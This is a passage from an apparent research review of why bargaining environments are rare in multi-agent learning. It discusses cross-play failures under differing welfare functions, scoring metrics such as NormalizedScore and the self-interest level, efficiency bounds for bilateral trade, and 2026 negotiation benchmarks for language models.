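In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. Both agents have to step on the Cooperation coin together to collect it. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if the agents always go for the Cooperation coin, but one of them then gains more than the other. A rule that also accounts for equality would let the agent who gains less take a Disagreement coin now and then to narrow the gap, without retaliation. The same action can be a defection under a rule that only maximises the total payoff.

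The researchers trained agents with two algorithms, both of which had produced cooperation in social dilemmas. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), takes no welfare function as input. An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff. A LOLA learner also takes into account how its change will affect the partner's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, player 1's update is

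θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η set the step sizes. The middle term is ordinary learning. The last term steers the partner's learning in the direction that benefits player 1.

The second algorithm, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich devised in 2017, is a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. It trains one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishment when it detects a defection. The original version defines cooperation as maximising the total payoff, but Stastny and colleagues let the developer supply any welfare function. They used the utilitarian rule and an inequity-averse rule, which is the total payoff minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

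They then tested the agents in self-play and cross-play, separating cross-play pairs that shared a welfare function from pairs that did not. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the agents followed different principles or that they had learned incompatible ways of following the same one.

### What happened in cross-play

The clearest figures come from an earlier working draft by Stastny and colleagues from March 2021, which covered only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The table gives average payoffs per round in Bach or Stravinsky over 40 training runs. For LOLA in cross-play, the researchers drew 40 random pairs of agents from different runs.

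| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, different welfare functions | 0.00 | 0.00 |

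Both LOLA players lost about half their payoff when paired with a partner from another training run. Their cross-play averages were close to the 1.33 and 0.67 that two players would get by randomising independently in the game's third equilibrium. The agents had in effect acquired different norms by accident during training. Their policies looked back only one round, and most runs settled on one of three patterns: always B, always S, or alternating between them. Each pattern is efficient, and each is the best outcome under some welfare function.

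The tit-for-tat agents show how much the welfare function matters. When both agents used the same welfare function, training them separately barely reduced their payoffs. When they used different ones, both got nothing, regardless of which player used which.

The later paper by Stastny and colleagues extended the comparison to all four environments. In the two social dilemmas, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, performance dropped slightly between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. In Bach or Stravinsky, the sharp drop occurred because the tit-for-tat agents did not treat the mismatch as defection and had no way to respond to it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, it occurred because they classified some of the partner's actions as defection and punished the partner, even though it was following an impartial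 rule.

To make this comparison, the researchers had to decide how to classify agents and which runs to keep. LOLA takes no welfare function, so they sorted its agents by the outcomes they reached in self-play. In the asymmetric Coin Game, almost all the LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. The researchers labelled those slightly nearer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian, and pairing them with the rest caused little additional failure. They also discarded tit-for-tat runs in Bach or Stravinsky where agents trained on the utilitarian rule learned the egalitarian outcome. The results therefore show how badly agents do when they actually follow different rules, not how often training would produce such agents.

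### NormalizedScore

To compare the four environments, Stastny and colleagues needed a number that did not favour one rule. Their solution, NormalizedScore, starts from a set *W* of admitted welfare functions. For each one, it measures how far the agents got from the disagreement point towards the best result that this welfare function allows. It then keeps the highest of these values:

NormalizedScore(π) = max over *w* in *W* of [*w*(π) − *w*(π^d)] / [max *w* − *w*(π^d)]

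Here π is the pair of policies, π^d is a pair that represents failed cooperation, and max *w* is the highest value of *w* any pair of policies can reach. Agents get the full score of 1 if their result is the best possible under at least one admitted rule.

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky shows how the score works. The disagreement point is (0, 0). The highest possible values are 5 for the sum of the payoffs, 2 for the smaller payoff, and 4.5 for the Nash product. The researchers allowed the utilitarian and inequity-averse rules, but this example uses the smaller payoff in place of the inequity-averse rule because it is easier to calculate by hand and favours the same agreement.

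| Outcome | Sum only | Smallest payoff only | Sum and smallest payoff | Sum, smallest payoff and Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,1 (both choose B) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,1.5 (fair coin) | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2,2 (both choose S) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0,0 (no agreement) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer accepts the sum and the smallest payoff as principles, both pure agreements score 1 and the coin toss scores 0.9, so a compromise between two defensible outcomes scores lower than either. Accepting the Nash product as well raises the coin toss to 1, even though the agents did nothing differently. The score depends on whose principles the designer accepts, and because it is the highest value under any of them, adding a principle can raise an agent's score but never lower it.

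Taking the maximum can also give different scores to experiments with the same average payoffs. Suppose half the pairs in an experiment settle on B and half on S. Each pair scores 1, so the average score is 1. If every pair tosses a shared coin instead, the average payoffs are still 3 and 1.5, but each pair scores 0.9 when the first two rules are admitted.

Scoring also requires choosing a baseline. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the researchers set it at (0, 0), the payoff when the agents punish each other so thoroughly that neither collects anything. If the baseline were what each agent could earn from its own Disagreement coins, the same imperfect play would score lower.

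Despite these weaknesses, the score still separates agreement from breakdown in every column of the table and penalises demands that no impartial rule supports. In the game with equilibria at 15,10 and 1,11, if one player holds out for the second and gets it, the players' combined payoff is 12 out of a possible 25. The sum is the most favourable of the three rules for this outcome, so it scores 0.48 even when all three are allowed. NormalizedScore works well for testing whether agents cooperated under some reasonable principle, but less well for ranking the agents that did, because many of them will tie at 1.

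### How far the rules disagree

The choice of rule would matter less if the defensible rules usually produced similar outcomes. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart their outcomes can be. It rescales every two-player problem so that the disagreement point is (0,0) and each player's highest possible payoff is 1. The distance between two rules is the largest gap between their outcomes across all such problems.

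The Nash rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which on this scale gives both players the same payoff, choose outcomes at most 0.373 apart. The utilitarian outcome can be 0.707 away from either, which is half the distance between opposite corners of the square (1.41). That gap is largest when the players divide a fixed amount but player 1 can produce slightly more total value by taking everything. The utilitarian rule then gives player 1 almost all of it, while the other two rules stay close to an equal split. A designer who left out the utilitarian rule would therefore face a narrower disagreement. Steinerberger mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

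But a small difference between the two rules can still cause a complete breakdown. They are furthest apart in a problem where the Nash rule gives payoffs of 1/2 and 1, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives 2/3 each. If player 1 insists on 2/3 and player 2 on 1, the demands are incompatible, because a payoff of 2/3 for player 1 leaves at most 2/3 for player 2. If neither gives way, both get nothing. Steinerberger's distance measures how much the rules' recommendations differ, but not the payoffs lost when agents act on different ones.

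Putting payoffs on a common scale can also remove a disagreement between rules. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 can get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2. If each payoff is divided by that player's maximum, the two agreements become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The game is then symmetric, and every impartial rule recommends choosing between the agreements with a fair coin. The conflict between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules in the standard example therefore comes entirely from treating a point for player 1 as equal to a point for player 2.

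Rescaling does not remove the disagreement in every game. If the payoffs for S were 3,2 instead of 2,2, the rescaled agreements would be 1,0.5 and 0.75,1. Maximising the sum would then select S, while maximising the smallest payoff would select a coin toss that lands on B one time in three and gives each player 0.83. A designer who wants to test normative disagreement that survives a change of units should therefore use payoffs like these.

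### Flexible agents and stubborn partners

A benchmark also influences what kind of agent developers build. Stastny and colleagues proposed agents that can follow more than one norm, and tested a version of tit-for-tat that takes a set of welfare functions. The agent starts with one function. If it detects that its partner is following a different one of these functions, it draws again from the set. It punishes only when the partner's behaviour fits none of the functions in the set.

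In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, a utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse agent had a NormalizedScore of 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when the utilitarian agent met a partner that accepted both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse rules. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only if the two agents had no rule in common.

However, an agent that accepts either rule ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. The working draft by Stastny and colleagues illustrates this with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent announces the rules it is willing to follow. If the two lists overlap, the agents pick a common rule at random, and if not, each falls back on the rule that favours it. The payoffs are:

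| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: utilitarian only | Player 2: inequity-averse only | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both rules, they get 3 and 1.5 on average. But player 1 could then get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian rule, and player 2 could get 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse one, so it is not an equilibrium for both to accept both rules. In every equilibrium without randomisation, the payoffs are (4, 1) or (2, 2), so the players face the original bargaining problem again when they choose which rules to accept.

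An appendix to the 2021 paper gives a more general argument. Suppose player 1 follows its half of the B,B equilibrium and player 2 follows its half of the S,S equilibrium. Player 1 cannot get more than 2, its payoff at S,S. If it could, it would gain by abandoning S,S, and S,S would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot get more than 1, its payoff at B,B. If player 2 gave way when player 1 insisted, it would do better than in a breakdown, but player 1 could then get 4 by insisting, and S,S would no longer be an equilibrium. An agent that makes itself more robust to other norms beyond this limit becomes exploitable.

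A benchmark score for reaching agreement, NormalizedScore included, therefore favours agents that give way. Developers who optimised for it could produce negotiators that always agree and always get the worse deal. A designer can guard against this by also reporting exploitability, but then has to decide how much exploitability to accept in exchange for robustness, which the game's structure does not determine.

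### The Concordia contest

The organisers of a large contest for language-model agents faced the same question and chose settings where it mostly does not arise. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the contest, which ran in 2024 on Google DeepMind's text-based simulator Concordia. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

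There were five types of scenario:

- **Reality show.** Contestants play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with conversation in between.
- **Pub coordination.** Friends with different favourite pubs decide where to meet, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling.** Two to four fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds.
- **Labour action.** Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
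- **State formation.** The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over their own people.

In some runs, copies of the submitted agent were the majority, and in others a single copy joined a group of the organisers' agents. On a scale where 0 was the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 the highest, the average was 0.426. Requirements for negotiation, persuasion and coordination each lowered a scenario's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Given the model's age and size, the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but the scoring design is still relevant.

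Smith and colleagues wanted scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. They divided strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones in advance, and designed the other players so that cooperation would pay. They write that knowing beforehand what counts as cooperative lets them "sidestep" well-known problems of comparing welfare between people. This is the most direct evidence that the scoring problem affects how designers work, although they present avoiding it as an advantage of their approach and do not say it was why they chose that approach. They probably knew the difficulty well, since Jesse Clifton co-authored both the contest paper and the 2021 paper on normative disagreement.

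The contest included bargaining problems. Its pub coordination scenario closely resembles Bach or Stravinsky, and its haggling scenario is an ordinary dispute over price. In haggling, it is easy to say that a deal is more cooperative than no deal, but much harder to say which price is the cooperative one. The contest's classification does not require an answer. In theory, the protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who act cooperatively, but the organisers used each agent's own returns, on the grounds that agents needed to cooperate to do well. A merchant who gets a better price out of the same deal therefore scores higher. This approach lets a benchmark include bargaining problems, but its definition of cooperation leaves out the disagreement over how to divide the gains.

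### Scoring each agent on its own payoff

A bargaining benchmark is possible even without a single right answer. A negotiator's job is to get a good result for the party it represents, so a benchmark can score that result without judging whether it is fair. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition already counts agents' own payoffs in its rankings.

Own-payoff scores depend heavily on the partners. In the protocol above, suppose a share *f* of player 1's possible partners accept both rules and the rest accept only the inequity-averse one. If player 1 insists on the utilitarian rule, it gets 4 with the flexible partners and nothing with the others, for an average of 4*f*. If it accepts both rules, it gets 3 with the flexible partners and 2 with the others, for an average of 2 + *f*. Insisting gives the higher average if more than two thirds of the partners are flexible. The organiser could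 therefore reverse the ranking of an agent that insists and one that accepts both rules by changing the mix of partners.

Similarly, in the Concordia contest, the agent that Smith and colleagues ranked first in the evaluation phase, with an Elo rating of 1588, came last by Elo when the final six played each other, and the agent that had been fourth won. Elo ratings can be unstable when agents are closely matched. Three voting methods placed the earlier leader fourth instead of last, but they also ranked the new winner first.

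An agent's score also depends on its partners in social dilemmas. In a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, a constant defector does well among agents that always cooperate and badly among agents that punish defection. Researchers who accept this dependence in social dilemmas have no special reason to reject it in bargaining problems. They can publish the mix of partners and report results separately for each type of partner.

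A more serious limitation is that an agent's own payoff measures how well it negotiates but not whether the negotiation failed. Player 1 averages 2 if the players always agree on S, which is efficient. It also averages 2 if they agree on B half the time and otherwise get nothing, which wastes half of what was available. A benchmark for bargaining failure therefore also needs a measure for the pair.

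### Measuring waste without choosing a fair split

Such a measure does not need a theory of fairness, because people who disagree about which agreement is best can still recognise that everyone could have done better. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the two agreements pay (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the lotteries between them form a straight line on which player 2 gets 3 − *V*₁/2 when player 1 gets *V*₁. The LOLA agents in the working draft averaged 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. Multiplying both payoffs by about 2.22 gives 2.89 and 1.56, which is on the line, so the agents got 45% of what they could have had in the same proportions. In self-play, they got about 90%. Both agreements and a fair coin flip between them score 100%, and a breakdown scores 0%.

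This calculation measures the loss from separate training without relying on a list of admitted principles. However, it gives full marks to any efficient outcome, including the 1,11 outcome that no impartial rule supports. It also requires the designer to know the best feasible outcomes. A program can find these easily in a small matrix game or in a negotiation with a fixed list of possible deals, but not in a grid world where agents act for hundreds of steps.

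Recent theory takes the idea further. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. One of their examples is a version of Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. With binding commitments and side payments, the players can replace this game with one in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5:

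| Outcome | Original game | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The strategic situation is the same as before, so the players should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, nobody does worse than before and at least one player does better. An evaluator can recognise the change as an improvement without deciding who should have swerved. A benchmark could compare mechanisms in the same way, although this assumes that players treat the two games alike.

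When several improvements are available, the question of how to distribute the gains returns. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games and, when they allowed side payments, found at least one improvement of this kind in 46% of them. In 8% of all games, both players could gain but preferred different improvements. In those cases, if one player got its favourite, the other received on average only 9% of the most it could have gained. With a compromise based on the Nash rule, the players received 62% of their maximum gain on average. The utilitarian, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules gave similar averages. Because these figures are averages over the two players, they cannot show who gains from one rule and loses from another. But a researcher can still measure how difficult a bargaining problem is without first deciding which rule is fair.

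### Social dilemmas with unequal players

The explanation also assumes that social dilemmas don't have this problem, which is true only if the players are alike. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) created unequal versions of Coin Game and Commons Harvest. In one version of Coin Game, a high-reward agent gets 1.5 for each coin and a low-reward agent gets 0.5. The low-reward agent loses 1 when the high-reward agent takes its coin, while the high-reward agent loses 3 when the low-reward agent does the same.

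Total payoff no longer shows whether the agents are cooperating in this game. When the low-reward agent picks up a coin of its own colour, the group gains 0.5. If the high-reward agent takes that coin instead, it gains 1.5 and its partner loses 1, so the group still gains 0.5. A utilitarian would consider these outcomes equally good, but an egalitarian would not.

Scoring outcomes by how equal they are does not solve the problem either. Demir and colleagues tested two established training methods that reward agents for keeping their payoffs close to others'. In the harvesting game, half of the ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and half earned 0.5, and each could use a beam to temporarily remove others from the game. Under the first method, which penalises differences in reward, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining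 apples. Under the second, which sets a target ratio between an agent's own reward and everyone else's, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward agents because removing them narrowed the gap.

The researchers solved this by comparing each agent's reward with that agent's own range of rewards. They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. Mutual cooperation then gives rewards of −1 and −6. Scaled to each prisoner's own range, both rewards become 0.67, so the two appear equally cooperative. The researchers also gave each agent a weight for how strongly it should care about others, and chose the weights by hand to suit the environment. With these changes, and a third that lets agents rely on local information, the agents learned to cooperate faster.

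Both adjustments involve a view of fairness. Measuring each prisoner against their own range ignores the five extra years, and someone who believes the worse-off prisoner deserves compensation would object. Demir and colleagues also note that even finding the Pareto-optimal outcomes is difficult when agents have unequal reward ranges. They reported results separately for each type of agent and, in Coin Game, measured the share of coins that agents collected in their own colour.

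That second measure works because the colours act as property rights. The rules assign each coin to a player, so the designer can recognise cooperation without comparing the agents' welfare. Bach or Stravinsky has no equivalent rule giving either player a claim to the choice of concert. Bargaining problems are therefore harder to score than even unequal social dilemmas, but much of the difficulty comes from inequality between the players, which the standard social dilemma environments avoid by making all agents alike. The scoring problem explains why designers prefer identical players and a single headline number better than it explains why bargaining environments are scarce.

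## Whether the lack of a common measure explains the gap

A second explanation for the shortage of bargaining environments is that the field has no common measure, so results from different environments do not form a body of knowledge. Results can be hard to compare even when researchers agree on which outcome is best and have no dispute over fairness. The best possible total might be 500 points in one game and 5,000 in another. If one pair of negotiators signs the ideal contract on the first day and another pair on the tenth, researchers have to decide how much to count the nine-day delay against the second pair.

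### Total return, sustainability and equality

Du and colleagues describe three general measures in the literature on social dilemmas:

- **Total return** is the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode.
- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents receive their rewards.
- **Equality** is 1 − *G*, where *G* is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

If *N* agents earn rewards *R*₁ to *R*_N with an average of *R̄*, the Gini coefficient is

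*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N*²*R̄*)

For two agents that earn 4 and 1, the sum of the differences is 3 + 3 = 6 and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 2.5 = 20, so *G* is 0.3 and equality is 0.7. Sustainability shows whether a group has used up its resource early. In a harvesting game of 2,000 steps, a group that picks apples at a steady rate scores about 1,000, while one that picks them all in the first 100 steps scores about 50.

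These measures are hard to compare between games. Sustainability depends on the length of the episode. If one agent takes everything, equality is 0.5 in a group of two but 0.14 in a group of seven. The Gini coefficient is undefined when the average reward is zero, which can happen in Coin Game because rewards can be negative. Total return depends on how many apples the designer lets grow. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven agents in each of two standard games, with episodes of equal length. The best average total was 540 in Commons Harvest and 4,613 in Clean Up, but this does not mean that the agents cooperated eight times as well in Clean Up.

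The measures can also conflict within a game. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned the river full-time and picked no apples. The experiment gave it a share of the other agents' rewards. If the other six agents picked equally, equality in apples would be 0.86, while a group in which everyone neglected the river and picked equally few apples would score 1.

Many papers add measures that fit only their own game or method, such as the amount of waste cleared, the share of an agent's collected coins that match its colour, or how often agents reward each other. In 2023, five years after Clean Up appeared and six years after Commons Harvest, Du and colleagues found "little consensus" on how to measure cooperativeness and called for new, general measures. Research on social dilemmas had flourished without a common measure, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why research on bargaining did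 not.

### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues have since proposed a more general measure, the self-interest level. They imagine that each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a game with *n* agents, agent *i* then receives

*R*ᵢ′ = *sR*ᵢ + [(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)] × (the sum of the others' rewards)

The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent prefers to cooperate. It cannot be below 1/*n*, because when *s* = 1/*n* each agent receives the group's average reward and so prefers whatever maximises the total. A low level means that agents must share much of their reward before they all prefer to cooperate.

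For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the background section, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. After sharing, a player facing a cooperator gets −1 by cooperating and −3(1 − *s*) by defecting. A player facing a defector gets −3*s* by cooperating and −2 by defecting. In both cases cooperation is better if *s* is below 2/3, so the self-interest level is 2/3. Multiplying every payoff by ten would not change this level, so it is easier to compare across games than total return.

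In grid worlds, researchers have to estimate the level by training agents. Willis and colleagues started with selfish agents and gradually made them share more, until the group's total was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. With seven agents, for which the minimum is 0.14, they estimated a level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Clean Up therefore seems to be the slightly harder dilemma, although five training runs per game are weak evidence for a ranking.

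By the same method, the game Externality Mushrooms is not a social dilemma. Agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward everyone. Sharing rewards did not raise the group's total. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does well in the long run by eating the ones that benefit everyone.

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no self-interest level because it is not a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define one. Their definition requires that an agent that cooperates raises the total payoff, whatever the others do. In this game, the players get 4,1 if both choose Bach and 2,2 if both choose Stravinsky, and neither choice meets the requirement. If cooperating means choosing Bach, player 1 reduces the total from 4 to 0 by cooperating when player 2 has chosen Stravinsky. If it means choosing Stravinsky, player 1 reduces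 the total from 5 to 0 by cooperating when player 2 has chosen Bach. The definition correctly separates the game from social dilemmas, but it does not measure how difficult the bargaining problem is.

Sharing rewards does affect the game, however:

| Share each player keeps | Both choose B | Both choose S |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Two thirds | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Half | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

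Once the players keep less than two thirds of their rewards, both prefer B. This threshold could serve as a measure of how strongly their interests conflict, by analogy with the self-interest level, but it would leave out two sources of failure. First, two agents that have both learned to choose S still have no reason to switch, so separately trained agents could still go to different concerts. Second, the players would have to agree on how much to share. Of the two sharing rules in the table, player 1 would rather keep two thirds and get 3, while player 2 would rather keep half and get 2.5. Willis and colleagues use a single value of *s* for the whole group, which is reasonable when the agents are alike, but in a bargaining problem the players would also have to bargain over *s*.

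### Why the deal rate misleads

A defender of the explanation could reply that social dilemma research never needed an ideal measure because total return was good enough. All the mixed-motive studies in the 2023 review report it in some form. Within a single game, a higher total usually means that the agents handled the dilemma better, and readers accept it as evidence of progress. On this view, bargaining research stalled because it had no default measure that readers would accept as easily.

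The obvious candidate for a common measure is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. It is easy to count, has the same scale in every environment and does not require a view about fairness, but it can be low even when everyone negotiates well. In the fighting-cost example from the background section, a rational A makes an offer that B rejects half the time. The deals that go through avoid the costliest fights, so they capture 25 of the 35 points that agreement could save on average, or 71%. If A always made the safe offer, the deal rate would double but A would earn less.

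The deal rate can also overstate success. It counts a deal as a full success even if one side loses money or the deal came so late that little of its value was left.

But total return is as good a default for bargaining over money as it is for a social dilemma. If a seller values an object at 40 and a buyer values it at 60, any price in between produces a combined gain of 20, which economists call the gains from trade. An evaluator can divide the total gains the parties realised by the total available, without deciding which price was fair. The defender's reply is therefore strongest for games like asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the agreements have different totals, and weak for the haggling tasks that make up much of the negotiation literature. For games like asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, NormalizedScore and the pair-level measure of waste from the previous section are partial substitutes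 for a common measure.

### How much rational negotiators can achieve

An efficiency of 80% might mean that the agents bargained badly or that nobody could have done much better. To tell the difference, a tester needs a baseline, and for trade under private information, economists have had one for more than forty years. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own valuation of an object but not the other's. They asked what any bargaining procedure could achieve if it met three conditions:

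- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Neither party gains by pretending to have a different valuation.
- No outsider adds money.

Even with the second condition, the result covers every bargaining game with rational players, including games in which they misrepresent their valuations. Any such game is equivalent to a procedure in which both players tell the truth to a mediator, who then carries out the strategies they would have used themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the two parties' possible valuations form overlapping ranges, and every value in those ranges can occur, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

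They worked out the case where both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the object more than the seller half the time, and then by 1/3 on average. If every beneficial trade took place, the average gain would therefore be 1/6, counting the cases without a trade as zero. But the three conditions imply that the valuations must differ by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that take place, so a feasible procedure has to give up some trades with small gains.

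The best procedure completes a trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The probability density of a difference *d* is 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from *d* = 1/4 to *d* = 1, = 9/64

Under the best possible rules, two rational negotiators would capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the available gains from trade of 1/6. They would reach a deal in only 9/16, or about 56%, of the cases where a deal would benefit both.

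A simple game achieves this result. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with valuation *v* asks for 2*v*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with valuation *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the seller's valuation is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They fail to trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

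The baseline changes with the distribution of valuations. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half the available gains and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed the guaranteed share between 31.7% and 73.6%. The baseline can reach 100% if a designer allows only a few valuations. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller values the object at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every beneficial trade.

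Fixed prices also provide a lower reference point, since they require no negotiating skill. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), if the seller's median valuation is no higher than the buyer's, any price between the two medians achieves at least half the available gains. In the uniform case, a fixed price of 1/2 achieves 75%. A tester could therefore compare a pair of agents with 75% and 84%, instead of only with a perfect score that rational agents could not reach.

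Real agents can exceed the 84% baseline, because it assumes that both sides misrepresent their valuations when doing so benefits them. Two agents that always disclosed their true valuations could complete every beneficial trade. But at least one of them could then gain by misreporting, so a pair that scores above 84% may be easy to exploit.

### Two measurement schemes from 2026

Recent studies of language models measure several aspects of bargaining instead of relying on the deal rate. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which a model negotiates a price with a simulated buyer or seller. A program sets the simulated party's offers, and a language model only puts them into words. The evaluator knows the simulated party's price limit, urgency and negotiating stance, but the tested model does not. In a third of the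 episodes, no price would suit both sides, so the right decision is to walk away.

TERMS-Bench has six measures: how much surplus the model gets overall, how often it closes a deal when one is possible, how much it gets from those deals, how often it agrees when it should not, how accurate its beliefs about the other side are, and how often it breaks the rules. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models and three fixed rules, each on the same 1,800 episodes. The table shows some of the results for episodes in which a deal was possible. In the third column, a failed negotiation counts as zero.

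| Negotiator | Deal rate | Share of surplus, all episodes | Share of surplus, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.660 | 0.672 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.363 |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

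Every language model except GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, had a deal rate above 95%, so the deal rate alone barely distinguishes them. Doubao closed almost every deal but got little more than half the surplus. GLM-5.1 missed more deals than Claude Opus 4.7 and still earned more overall, which is the same trade-off that A faces in the fighting-cost example.

Like other own-payoff scores, however, these surplus figures do not measure bargaining failure. If the model gets 52% of the surplus from a deal, the other side gets 48% and nothing is wasted. Since the parties negotiate only over price and delay carries no penalty in the main test, they lose value only when they miss a possible deal. The results mostly show that these models rarely fail in this way against this simulated partner.

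The design is still useful for finding out why an agent falls short. Because the evaluator knows how the simulated party behaves, a program can calculate the best strategy against it. GLM-5.1 came closest, with 76.8% of that strategy's surplus. Zhang and colleagues also gave models the exact probabilities of what the other side was like, and then told them what it was actually like. The probabilities closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the best strategy. Knowing the truth closed the rest, so the model's main difficulty was deciding what to do under uncertainty.

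The measures also remained consistent when the researchers replaced the artificial prices with data on 831 Amazon products. Across the eleven models tested in both versions, the rankings by surplus had a correlation of 0.90. This is better evidence of comparability than most social dilemma measures have, although both versions used the same program for the other side.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied models that negotiate with each other. A buyer and a seller bargain over the quantity and total payment for goods that cost 30 a unit to make and sell for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, but the seller does not. They have ten rounds to agree, and a deal is worth less to each of them the later they reach it. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in round 3 is worth 81% of the same deal in round 1.

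Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. They compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides negotiate optimally and draw the right conclusions from each other's offers. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model faced a copy of itself, the results were:

| Measure | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
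| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the best possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the best possible surplus, after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

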